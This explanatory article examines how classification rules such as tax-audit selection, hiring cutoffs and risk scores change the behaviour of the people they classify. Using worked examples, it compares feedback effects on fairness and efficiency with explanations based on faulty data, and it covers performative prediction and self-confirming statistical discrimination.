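# When a classifier changes the people it classifies: fairness and efficiency tradeoffs from equilibrium feedback

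## How does a classifier change the behaviour it measures?

A classifier turns a signal about a person into a favourable or unfavourable decision. A bank uses a credit score to grant or refuse a loan, an employer uses a test result to hire or reject an applicant, and a tax authority uses a tax return to decide whether to open an audit. The decision-maker cares about something it cannot observe at the time, such as whether the borrower will repay or whether the taxpayer has reported honestly.

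Two research traditions study such decisions and the groups they affect. Algorithmic fairness, a field about twenty years old, asks how to judge and correct procedures whose errors fall more heavily on one group than on another. The older economic literature on statistical discrimination studies unequal treatment that comes from valid inference rather than dislike of a group. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022), the two differ mainly in how they treat the hidden trait. Fairness researchers have typically taken it as fixed, while economists have often modelled it as something people decide to acquire, partly based on how they expect others to judge them. If the economists are right, a rule alters the behaviour it measures, and even a correct model with complete data could leave groups unequal or waste effort, depending on how people respond.

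### The parts of the model

Tax audits are a useful running example. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Of these, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of the 43 were in operation. In most cases the software produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to pursue the audit. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2025), says the newer selection models are meant to reduce the burden on compliant taxpayers. The political scientists Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, cite IRS algorithms as a case where accuracy and behavioural goals conflict, because software that detects under-reporting also discourages it.

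The formal model leaves out the official, so the decision depends only on the score. The authority is the *designer*, which chooses the rule to serve some goal. Each taxpayer either reports honestly, which counts as *compliance*, or under-reports. The authority sees only a *signal*, a score that tends to be higher for honest returns, and the favourable decision is "no audit". The *stakes*, r, are how much better off a person is without an audit than with one. Complying has a *cost*, c, which includes the extra tax, record-keeping and forgone income, and which only the taxpayer knows. The cost can be negative, since some people would feel worse if they cheated.

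Two rates summarise any rule. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the chance that someone who complied gets a favourable decision, which here means that the authority leaves an honest taxpayer alone. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the chance that it also leaves an under-reporter alone. In this literature a "positive" is the decision people want, although fraud investigators often use the word for a flagged return. Both rates depend on the rule and on how informative the score is, but not on how many people comply.

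### The compliance formula

Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, derive the response by comparing two expected payoffs. A taxpayer who complies gets the stakes with probability TPR and pays the cost, for a total of r × TPR − c. One who under-reports gets the stakes with probability FPR and pays no cost, for a total of r × FPR. Complying is at least as good when

r × TPR − c ≥ r × FPR, or equivalently c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

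The difference TPR − FPR is the *incentive gap*. Multiplied by the stakes, it is what a person gains by complying. Let F(x) be the share of people whose cost is x or less. Then

compliance rate = F(r × incentive gap).

The same expression describes hiring. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) uses a labour-market model that the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published in 1993. In this model, the stakes are the wage, compliance is acquiring a skill, and the share of skilled workers equals F evaluated at the product of the wage and the incentive gap.

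If the gap is zero, the rule gives nobody a reason to comply or not to comply, and the compliance rate is F(0), the share of people whose cost is zero or negative. This is called *sincere compliance*. The gap can be zero even when the score is informative. For example, a tax authority that audits everybody or nobody treats honest and dishonest taxpayers the same. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025) also analyses negative threshold rules, which give favourable decisions to people with scores below a cutoff. Under these rules, the gap can be negative.

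The formula applies only where people can still change their behaviour when they learn how the designer will judge them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, name tax compliance, regulatory adherence and benefit eligibility as suitable settings, and exclude past criminal history and medical diagnoses. People must also have some idea of the two rates, which is a hard condition to meet for tax audits. Of the 126 uses GAO counted, 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research, so taxpayers can respond only to what they believe about the rule.

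### A worked example

Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 and the stakes are 1,000. Under a lenient rule, the true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.3. The incentive gap is 0.5, so honest reporting is worth 500, and the half of taxpayers whose cost is below 500 report honestly. The rule spares 80% of the honest half and audits 70% of the dishonest half. Its accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 75%.

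The authority now considers a strict rule with rates of 0.5 and 0.1. An analyst tests it on last year's returns, half of which were honest, and calculates an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%. Once the rule is in force, the gap between the rates is only 0.4 and compliance falls to 40%, so actual accuracy is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74%. The analyst's figure was four points too low, and the test did not show that a fifth of the honest taxpayers would start under-reporting. Accuracy was higher than the analyst calculated because the strict rule is much better at catching under-reporters than at recognising honest returns, and there are now more under-reporters to catch.

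In that comparison the test on old data ranks the two rules correctly, but it can also rank rules in the wrong order. A very strict rule, with rates of 0.36 and 0.02, scores 67% on last year's returns, far behind the lenient rule. Once in force, it lowers compliance to 34% and reaches an accuracy of 77%, which is better than the lenient rule's 75%. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, call this the key challenge: the model that was best on the initial data is most likely no longer best on the data that follow its deployment.

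The fall in compliance depends on the simplifying assumption that an audit is equally bad for everyone. An honest taxpayer loses some time, while an under-reporter loses time, back taxes and a penalty. Suppose an audit costs the honest 200 and the dishonest 1,000. The gain from complying is then 1,000 × (1 − FPR) − 200 × (1 − TPR). The lenient rule produces 66% compliance and the strict rule 80%, so greater strictness now raises compliance. Penn and Patty acknowledge that they assume people value the favourable decision whether or not they deserve it, and they expect that under many other preferences, incentives would still depend on the two rates. The incentive in the audit formula does depend on both rates, but the direction of the effect can change. The simple version suits hiring better, where skilled and unskilled recruits earn the same wage.

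### Equilibrium, commitment and retraining

So far only the taxpayers have changed their behaviour. In an *equilibrium*, people respond best to the rule, and the rule is the designer's best choice given how people respond. Two ways of reaching an equilibrium can lead to different equilibria.

Under *commitment*, the designer predicts how people will respond to a rule, announces it and keeps to it afterwards. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the designer as leader. Under *retraining*, the designer repeatedly refits the rule to current behaviour and people adjust to each new rule, with neither side anticipating the other's response. If the process settles, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side wants to change its choice given what the other is doing.

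Suppose the authority cares only about accuracy and can choose between the lenient and the very strict rule. If it starts with the lenient rule and retrains, it keeps that rule, because on current data the lenient rule is 75% accurate and the very strict rule is 67% accurate. An authority that can commit to a rule picks the very strict one, because it is 77% accurate once people have responded to it. A retraining authority that started with the very strict rule would also keep it, so one population can have more than one equilibrium.

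Keeping to a rule can be hard, because the best rule to announce may not be the best one to apply once people have acted. Somerstep and colleagues give an extreme case, an employer who loses nothing by hiring an unskilled worker. Once applicants' skills are fixed, this employer does best to hire everyone if any of them are skilled. But if everyone gets the job, nobody has a reason to train, and the employer ends up with no skilled workers and a payoff of zero. An employer who commits to a cutoff does better, provided applicants believe the employer will keep to it.

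Such loops are known generally as *performative prediction*. A prediction is performative, as *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines it, when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In one of the paper's examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant with a high estimated risk of default, which raises the risk. The paper uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it brings about, so that retraining returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it brings about, so a designer who commits to a model would choose such a model. The tax model is a special case in which the rule changes the share of people who comply but not the distribution of scores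 among compliers or among non-compliers.

Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges quickly to a single stable model if the designer's loss function (the penalty for errors) is smooth and strongly curved and the data do not shift too sharply when the model changes. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is not met. In their simplest counterexample, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is above one half and 1 when it is below, so a designer who keeps refitting the model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. In a simulation based on credit data, retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly to the model and diverged when they reacted strongly.

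Finding the optimal model is usually harder than finding a stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that one can check stability by looking at a single model and the data it generates, but checking optimality requires comparing it with every alternative, each on its own data. This helps explain why retraining is the usual practice. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would leave them with too little data to retrain their models when, for instance, new tax laws change how people comply. The officials were describing changes from outside, but in the compliance formula the selection rule also causes change.

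### Three meanings of efficiency

Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, in a later overview also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), observe that a firm with little influence can only predict better, while a firm with a lot of influence may also profit from steering the population. Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo remark in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) that accuracy can then become "a paradoxical notion", and that the choice of loss function may express very different objectives. Calling a rule efficient therefore means little without specifying the measure of efficiency.

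One measure is the *designer's payoff*. In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty let the designer put a value on each of four outcomes, defined by whether a person complies and whether they get the favourable decision. A designer who wants accuracy gives one point to each correct decision and none to errors. One who wants compliance gives one point for every complier, whatever the decision. Penn and Patty also describe a predatory designer, who gains when people fail to comply and suffer for it.

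Another measure is *total compliance*, which matters to a government that needs revenue or an economy that needs skills, whatever the designer wants. The last is the *welfare of those classified*, which is their expected stakes minus their costs. Under the lenient rule in the example, compliers receive 800 on average and bear an average cost of 250, while non-compliers receive 300, so average welfare is 425 per taxpayer.

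| Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate | Compliance rate | Accuracy | Average payoff per taxpayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit nobody | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1,000 |
| Lenient | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50% | 75% | 425 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40% | 74% | 180 |
| Very strict | 0.36 | 0.02 | 34% | 77% | 78 |
| Audit everybody | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The best rule depends on the measure. An authority that audits everybody is never wrong, because nobody has any reason to be honest and so everyone it audits has cheated. Taxpayers as a group do best if the authority audits nobody, if we leave out the public services that their taxes would have paid for. Of the five rules, the lenient one produces the most compliance.

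The conflict also appears in richer models. In the simple hiring model, Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on wages and profits, an employer who commits gets at least as high a payoff as one who reacts, and a more skilled workforce. In their simulation of a market with a continuous range of skill, commitment still generally raised skills and the employer's payoff, but workers' total welfare was lower than under a reactive employer. Penn and Patty find, also against intuition, that everyone a designer classifies can end up better off in expectation if the designer gains more from punishing people. This is because the designer may then choose a rule that makes non-compliance more attractive.

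### Two fairness criteria

When several groups face the same designer, two statistical criteria dominate the discussion. *Error-rate balance* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. For groups X and Y,

TPR(X) = TPR(Y) and FPR(X) = FPR(Y).

Honest taxpayers then have the same chance of escaping an audit in either group, and the same is true of dishonest taxpayers. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, regard this as fairness to the individual deciding how to behave. If the stakes are also equal across groups, two people with the same cost of complying have the same reason to comply.

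*Predictive parity* concerns what a decision reveals afterwards. It requires that a favourable decision imply the same probability of compliance in every group. Writing π for a group's compliance rate, that probability is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

and predictive parity holds when the expression has the same value for X and Y. Patty and Penn use a stricter version that asks the same of unfavourable decisions.

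Both criteria became prominent in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that Black defendants who were in fact low-risk were more likely than comparable white defendants to receive a high-risk score, which violates error-rate balance. The program's vendor appealed to predictive parity, replying that a high-risk score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

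In the tax example, suppose the authority applies the lenient rule to a second group whose costs of honest reporting run evenly from 0 to 2,000, perhaps because its members are self-employed and have more records to keep. The two rates are the same as before, so error-rate balance holds, and honest reporting is again worth 500. But only the quarter of this group with costs below 500 reports honestly. Among the returns the authority leaves alone, 73% are honest in the original group and 47% in the second, so predictive parity fails. Those percentages depend on each group's compliance rate, which is a response to the rule and would change under a different rule or different stakes.

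## What are the usual explanations of unequal outcomes, and what do they leave out?

In the tax example, one audit rule produced different compliance rates in two groups, even though the authority made no error about either group. Much of the research on unfair algorithms attributes such disparities to faulty data or a faulty model. Those faults are common and often easier to fix than feedback, so it makes sense to check for them first.

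### Faulty data and faulty models

The most familiar explanation is *data imbalance*, where the training data contain too few, or unrepresentative, examples of a group. A model fitted mostly to one group captures that group's patterns and does worse on everyone else. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that commercial image-analysis programs had difficulty classifying the gender of dark-skinned people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) suggests that the scarcity of dark-skinned faces in popular datasets may be responsible. A 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that newer versions of the same companies' programs made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Many of the earlier errors were therefore avoidable, but the follow-up could not determine how much of the improvement came from better data.

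A different fault is *label error*, where the recorded outcome is not the one the designer cares about. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but they usually have records only of arrests and convictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white Americans who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, particularly for minor drug crimes, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that minority defendants pose. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a program that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting health spending as a stand-in for health need. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

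Collecting more records of the same kind does not help, because the new records are distorted in the same way. The remedy is to predict an outcome that is recorded with less distortion. In criminal justice, designers often switch to predicting arrests for violent offences. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that the racial mix of people arrested for violence matches the mix in victims' reports and offenders' self-reports.

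The third fault is *model misspecification*, where the form of the model cannot express the true relation between signal and behaviour. COMPAS, the risk score for defendants, ignores gender, but women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Across the scale, women were about as risky as men who scored two points lower. Even with unlimited data, a formula that ignores gender would be wrong for both sexes. The remedy is a model that can treat the groups differently, which is why Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

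### Splitting an error gap into its parts

A single disparity can have several causes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to separate some of them. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample. *Variance* is the error that arises because the resulting models disagree with one another, as they tend to when samples are small. *Bias*, used here in its statistical sense, is the error that arises when the models' typical prediction differs from the best possible one. *Noise* is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because the available variables do not settle the outcome. For each group,

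average error = noise + bias + variance,

and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

error gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only additional variables reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between the groups, a model can equalise their errors only by using new information or by accepting more bias or variance than necessary. Most methods for enforcing fairness do the latter, making predictions worse for one of the groups to offset the difference in noise.

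Chen and colleagues tested the approach on census records of 32,561 people, using a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. It also wrongly rated 3% of lower-earning women and 11% of lower-earning men as high earners. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. But when the researchers extended the trend to unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points remained in missed high earners, and about 8 points in people wrongly rated as high earners. The second gap was already about 8 points, so more data of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

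The remaining gaps probably reflect variables that the census did not record. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suspect the available variables explain men's pay in these jobs better than women's. If so, more detailed job categories might help.

A group's size is a poor guide to how accurate a model will be for it. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. Their model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the total, even though 71% of the patients were white. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, yet the model's error rates for them differed greatly. In a third dataset, of book reviews, errors were larger for female authors, and the researchers estimate that sampling more books by the less represented gender could eliminate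 the gap.

The method assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, so it cannot detect label error. It also treats the relation between variables and outcomes as fixed. If a rule changes how many people comply, the change does not appear as noise, bias or variance, because the data describe the new behaviour correctly.

### The static cost of fairness

Even with no fault in the data or the model, outcomes can differ between groups if signals are imperfect and the groups differ in risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues analyze this for judges' decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant, if released, would commit a violent crime, and let c be the number of prevented crimes that would offset the downsides of detaining someone. Detaining the defendant has a net benefit of p − c on average, so the best rule detains everyone for whom p exceeds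 c, whatever their race.

That single cutoff generally leads to different error rates between groups. The chance that a harmless defendant is detained depends on how many members of the group look risky, and so on the group's whole distribution of risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that two groups with the same average risk can have different error rates if one has more people at the high end.

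"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" measures the effect of a single risk cutoff on 3,377 defendants from Broward County. The paper's own risk model does not use race, and the cutoff is set to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk. This cutoff would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

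Equalising the second pair of figures requires a different cutoff for each race. The researchers estimate that this would increase violent crime by released defendants by 7%, and that 14% of detainees would have been released under the single cutoff. Equalising the overall detention rates would increase violent crime by 9%. These losses are the *static cost of fairness*, which is what a designer gives up to satisfy a fairness criterion when the population stays as it is.

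The same loss of accuracy appears in the tax example. The original group are employees, of whom 50% report honestly under the lenient rule, and the second group are self-employed, of whom 25% do. If the authority picks the most accurate rule for each group on current data, it keeps the lenient rule for employees, which is 75% accurate, and uses the very strict rule for the self-employed, which is 82.5% accurate, compared with 72.5% for the lenient one. An honest employee then has a 20% chance of an audit and an honest self-employed person a 64% chance, although the authority's figures are all correct. The authority could restore error-rate balance by applying the very strict rule to everybody. If the groups are the same size, average accuracy on current data would fall from about 79% to 75%, a static loss of four points.

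But taxpayers respond to the rules. Under the very strict rule, compliance falls to 34% among employees and 17% among the self-employed. Once people have adjusted, the separate rules are 81% accurate on average and the common rule is 82% accurate. Using the common rule now raises accuracy by one point instead of lowering it by four. This is a poor gain because it depends on about a third of the honest employees starting to cheat.

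Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, reach a similar result in a model of lending where repaying a loan raises a person's later credit score and defaulting lowers it. A policy that looked like the best available compromise on old data can turn out worse than a fairer one, both for the lender and for fairness. They also warn that when the lender's goal is accuracy, the improvement may come from borrowers becoming less qualified. They report that earlier researchers disagreed about whether the tradeoff between performance and fairness comes from real differences in qualification or from biased labels. They add another source, which is evaluating policies as if the population did not change.

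In the bail study, that practice was a deliberate simplification. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out long-term effects, and they say that an algorithm cannot alter the underlying risks in Broward County. Corbett-Davies and Goel also acknowledge that a single cutoff may be the wrong rule where equilibrium effects dominate. The simplification remains common. For example, *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) presents a method that lets a company adjust the balance between fairness and accuracy after training a model, and analyzes that balance with people's outcomes taken as given.

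### Two feedback loops

Researchers use the word "feedback" for two different processes. In *data-collection feedback*, a rule changes whose behaviour is recorded. In predictive policing, the standard example, software uses past records to forecast where crime will occur, police patrol the places with high forecasts, and the crimes they find become the data for the next forecast.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but by chance the records show 11 crimes in North and 10 in South. Every day the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, where it finds one crime. After 100 days, the records show 111 crimes in North and 10 in South, even though residents' behavior hasn't changed in either district.

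Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this process as random draws from an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. Police patrol the district whose colour is drawn. If they find a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes the same district more likely to be drawn next time. Ensign and colleagues use this kind of model to show why existing methods of predictive policing fail. They built on a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who applied PredPol, the best-known system, to records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The software would have concentrated patrols in a few neighbourhoods, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

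Since the records are at fault, better records can fix the problem. If the police sent some patrols to randomly chosen districts and counted crimes per patrol, they would find that North and South are alike. Ensign and colleagues also propose corrections that a police department can add to its existing software without changing its internal workings. They believe tools for predicting reoffending may suffer from the same loop, because courts learn whether people reoffend only if they release them.

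In *behavioural feedback*, people's behaviour changes, and the records may be perfect. When the authority moves the self-employed from the lenient to the very strict rule, about a third of those who had been honest start to under-report. A complete and accurate count would show fewer honest returns.

The two loops are easy to confuse because one system can contain both. A tax authority learns the truth only about the returns it audits, and its choice of audits also affects who reports honestly. If police patrols deter crime, they can reduce actual crime in a district while increasing recorded crime. Patty and Penn use the term *algorithmic endogeneity* for any situation where the data an algorithm processes depend on the algorithm, which covers both loops. An independent measure of behaviour, such as a survey of crime victims, can help distinguish them. The survey results should change if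 a new rule affects what people do, but not if it affects only the records.

### The claim that feedback is enough

Penn and Patty write in the conclusion of *Classification in Equilibrium* that tradeoffs between fairness and efficiency may come from "equilibrium feedback effects inherent in strategic environments" rather than from data imbalance or model misspecification. In a summary of their work on social outcomes, they add that a rule designed for accuracy can worsen inequality even when the data are highly accurate, because it may encourage compliance in some groups and discourage it in others.

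This claim is about what can happen. Penn and Patty say that they set problems of learning aside, and the designer in their model knows exactly how costs and signals are distributed. Faulty data or a faulty predictive model therefore can't explain a disparity, which makes their model a good test of whether feedback can cause one. But because it excludes these other causes, we can't use it to estimate how much of a real disparity comes from feedback. A real system may have too few examples, the wrong label and behavioural feedback all at once.

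The table below compares the explanations. "Unlimited clean data" means any number of representative records with correct outcomes, but no new variables.

| Explanation | What is wrong | Would unlimited clean data cure it? | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data imbalance | The data contain too few, or unrepresentative, examples of a group | Yes | Collect more examples from that group |
| Label error | The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters | Yes, if the outcomes are correct; more of the old records would not help | Measure or predict a better outcome |
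| Model misspecification | The model cannot express how signals relate to behaviour in each group | No | Use a more flexible model, or one for each group |
| Imperfect signals and different, fixed compliance rates | The data and model are correct, but the signal leaves doubt and the groups differ in risk | No | Measure more variables, or make errors less harmful |
| Data-collection feedback | The rule determines whose behaviour the records show | Yes, if the data come from outside the loop | Sample at random, or correct for where the designer looked |
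| Behavioural feedback | The data and model can be correct, but the rule changes how many people comply | No | Change the designer's goal, the stakes or the cost of complying |

The wrong remedy can make a problem look settled. Suppose the tax authority notices that only 17% of the self-employed report honestly and responds by collecting more data on them. The new data will confirm the 17%, and will also confirm that the very strict rule, with 87% accuracy, is the most accurate of the five for this group. The authority will therefore keep the rule that lowered compliance from 25% to 17%.

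### Are unequal costs or noisy signals the real cause?

A sceptic could object that feedback only passes on an existing disadvantage. The self-employed started with higher costs of honest reporting, so perhaps those costs are the real cause. Penn and Patty concede part of the point. In their model, a designer's best rules push two groups in opposite directions only if the groups differ in their costs or their signals.

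We can test the objection by changing one part of the tax example at a time. In the basic version, both groups start under the lenient rule, and the authority then refits each group's rule to current behaviour to maximise accuracy.

| Change to the example | Employees who report honestly | Self-employed who report honestly | Audit risk for an honest employee | Audit risk for an honest self-employed person |
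|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 17% | 20% | 64% |
| People do not respond to the new rule | 50% | 25% | 20% | 64% |
| The authority wants compliance instead of accuracy | 50% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| The score is perfect | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Both groups have the employees' costs | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The sceptic is right that the gap in this example requires unequal costs, since equal costs would close it completely. But the size of the gap also depends on the rule each group faces. When both groups face the lenient rule, the difference in costs produces a gap of 25 percentage points in compliance. The gap grows to 33 points when the authority applies a harsher rule to the self-employed, because some of them respond by cheating.

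The authority applies the harsher rule because it aims for accuracy. If it wanted as much honest reporting as possible, it would keep the lenient rule for both groups. Honest self-employed people face extra audit risk because of this aim, the imperfect score and the groups' different compliance rates. This extra risk would arise even if taxpayers did not respond to the rule, so the static account explains it well. Feedback explains the further fall in compliance.

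Honest people face audits only because the score is imperfect. If it were perfect, the authority would audit only cheats, and both groups would become more honest. But the gap in compliance would widen to 50 percentage points, because all employees have costs below the full stakes of 1,000, while only half of the self-employed do.

Noisy signals can also create a gap in behaviour. Suppose the self-employed have the same costs as employees, but the score is less informative about them, perhaps because fewer third parties report their income. Under the lenient rule, their true positive rate is 0.7 and their false positive rate is 0.4. Honest reporting is then worth 300 to the self-employed and 500 to employees, so 30% of the self-employed comply, compared with 50% of employees. The sceptic can fairly say that the noise came first, but it changes how many people are honest only because people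 respond to incentives. If behaviour were fixed, the noisier score would only cause more errors.

These causes do not each account for a fixed share of the gap, because their effects depend on one another. The response to a harsher rule adds 8 points to the gap when costs are unequal but nothing when they are equal, because equal costs give the authority no reason to treat the groups differently. It may be more useful to ask which causes somebody can change. In their work on fairness criteria, Penn and Patty assume that some differences in costs and signals persist even as individuals succeed or learn. Where that is true, a designer who wants to reduce a disparity has to do so through the rule and its consequences.

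The objection would be much weaker if groups with the same costs and the same signals could also end up unequal. In their survey of statistical discrimination, Patty and Penn distinguish two kinds of model. In those they name after the economist Edmund Phelps, the groups differ from the outset. In those named after Kenneth Arrow, the groups start out identical and come to behave differently because of what people believe about one another.

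## Can identical groups end up unequal when the data are complete and the model is correct?

Identical groups can end up unequal in the tax example. A retraining authority keeps the lenient rule or the very strict one, whichever it starts with. Suppose it starts with the lenient rule for one group and the very strict rule for another, and both groups have the same costs and equally informative scores. Half of the first group and 34% of the second then report honestly, although the groups differ only in the rule they started with.

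Economists have studied such traps since the early 1970s, mostly in hiring, where compliance means acquiring a skill.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

The idea goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who circulated *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971) as a working paper and published it in a book in 1973. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, set out the argument step by step. An employer can see a worker's group for free but has to pay for a test to learn whether the worker is skilled. If a share π of the group is skilled, the employer must test 1/π workers on average to find one skilled worker. Competition between employers then sets the wage for skilled work at

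wage = output of a skilled worker − cost of a test / π.

Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and a test costs 10. The wage is 80 in a group where half the workers are skilled, and 50 in a group where a fifth are. Workers train only if training costs less than the difference between the skilled and unskilled wage, so fewer people train in the second group, which keeps its wage low. Fang and Moro point out a gap in this model. A worker who turns out to be unskilled earns nothing in the skilled job, so unskilled workers should never accept that job.

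In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) moved the inequality from wages to job assignments. Paying two groups differently for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect, but proving that an employer promotes one group less readily is much harder. In their model, everyone in the better job earns the same. Workers decide whether to train and are then randomly matched with one of many identical employers. The employer sees a worker's group and a noisy signal, such as a test result, and gives the better job to workers whose signal is above a cutoff.

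An employer who expects few workers in a group to be skilled sets a higher cutoff for that group. When fewer workers are skilled, the same good signal is more likely to be a lucky result, so it is weaker evidence of skill.

Workers respond according to the compliance formula. Their incentive gap is zero when everyone passes or nobody does, and largest at a cutoff somewhere in between. In equilibrium, the employer's belief has to be true:

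π = F(stakes × incentive gap at the employer's best cutoff for π).

If only one value of π solves this equation, groups with the same costs and signals must end up alike. If several do, employers can hold different beliefs about two identical groups and be right about both. Coate and Loury prove that the equation has at least two solutions above zero if the stakes are high enough, or if employers gain enough from a skilled worker compared with what they lose from an unskilled one.

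### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from Coate and Loury. Signals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for people who do not comply and on 1 for people who do. The cost of complying follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the stakes are 4. These values are the same for both groups.

The employer accepts an applicant who is more likely than not to have complied. A signal x is e^(x − 0.5) times as likely to come from a complier as from a non-complier, so the employer accepts when π × e^(x − 0.5) is greater than 1 − π. This gives

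cutoff = 0.5 + ln((1 − π)/π).

Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The incentive gap is Φ(cutoff) − Φ(cutoff − 1), and the resulting compliance rate is Φ((4 × gap − 1)/0.5). This rate equals π at three values of π.

| | Low state | Middle state | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | 2.3% | 18.3% | 66.9% |
| Cutoff | 4.25 | 1.99 | −0.20 |
| True positive rate | 0.06% | 16% | 89% |
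| False positive rate | 0.001% | 2.3% | 58% |
| Gain from complying | 0.002 | 0.55 | 1.22 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 83% | 73% |

In the low state, the employer demands a signal of 4.25, which fewer than one in a thousand compliers reach. Complying is therefore worth almost nothing, and almost no one complies except the 2.3% whose cost of doing so is zero or negative. In the high state, the employer accepts most applicants but still prefers compliers. Complying is then worth 1.22, which is more than it costs two-thirds of the group.

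Suppose one group is in the high state and the other in the low state, and an applicant from each has a signal of 1, the average for compliers. The applicant from the high-state group has a 77% chance of having complied and gets the job, while the applicant from the low-state group has a 4% chance and does not. Both estimates are correct, and more data would not change them. As Coate and Loury put it, group identity is informative here only because employers expect it to be.

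The groups here have the same costs and signals, so feedback cannot just be passing on an earlier disadvantage in either, as the sceptic argued. But something still has to put the groups in different states, and the model does not explain what. Fang and Moro note that most theories of this kind explain why inequality persists but leave to history how it began and which group suffers.

### Which of the three states can last?

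The middle state is a tipping point. If compliance is slightly below it, at 17%, the employer's best cutoff lowers it to 15% in the next round. If compliance is slightly above it, at 20%, the best cutoff raises it to 23%. Two identical groups that start three points apart can therefore end up with very different compliance rates.

The high state is less stable than it appears in the table. If the employer fully refits the cutoff in each round and everybody then reconsiders whether to comply, the swings around the high state grow until the group falls into the trap. Compliance starts at 70%. The employer relaxes the cutoff, which makes complying less worthwhile, and compliance drops to 58%. The employer then tightens the cutoff and compliance jumps to 82%. The next cutoff is so lenient that compliance falls to 17%, which is below the tipping point. It then slides to 15%, 11%, 6% and 3%, and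 settles at about 2%.

The outcome changes if people adjust gradually. Suppose only a quarter of the group reconsiders in each round, perhaps because a new cohort replaces an old one. Starting from 70%, compliance then settles at 67%. Near the high state, the process settles if no more than about half of the group reconsiders at once. Coate and Loury define stability by the process in which everyone reconsiders at once, so the high state in this example would fail their test. In the case they illustrate, both the better and the worse state pass. Gradual adjustment seems closer to a real labour market, where people decide about training at different times.

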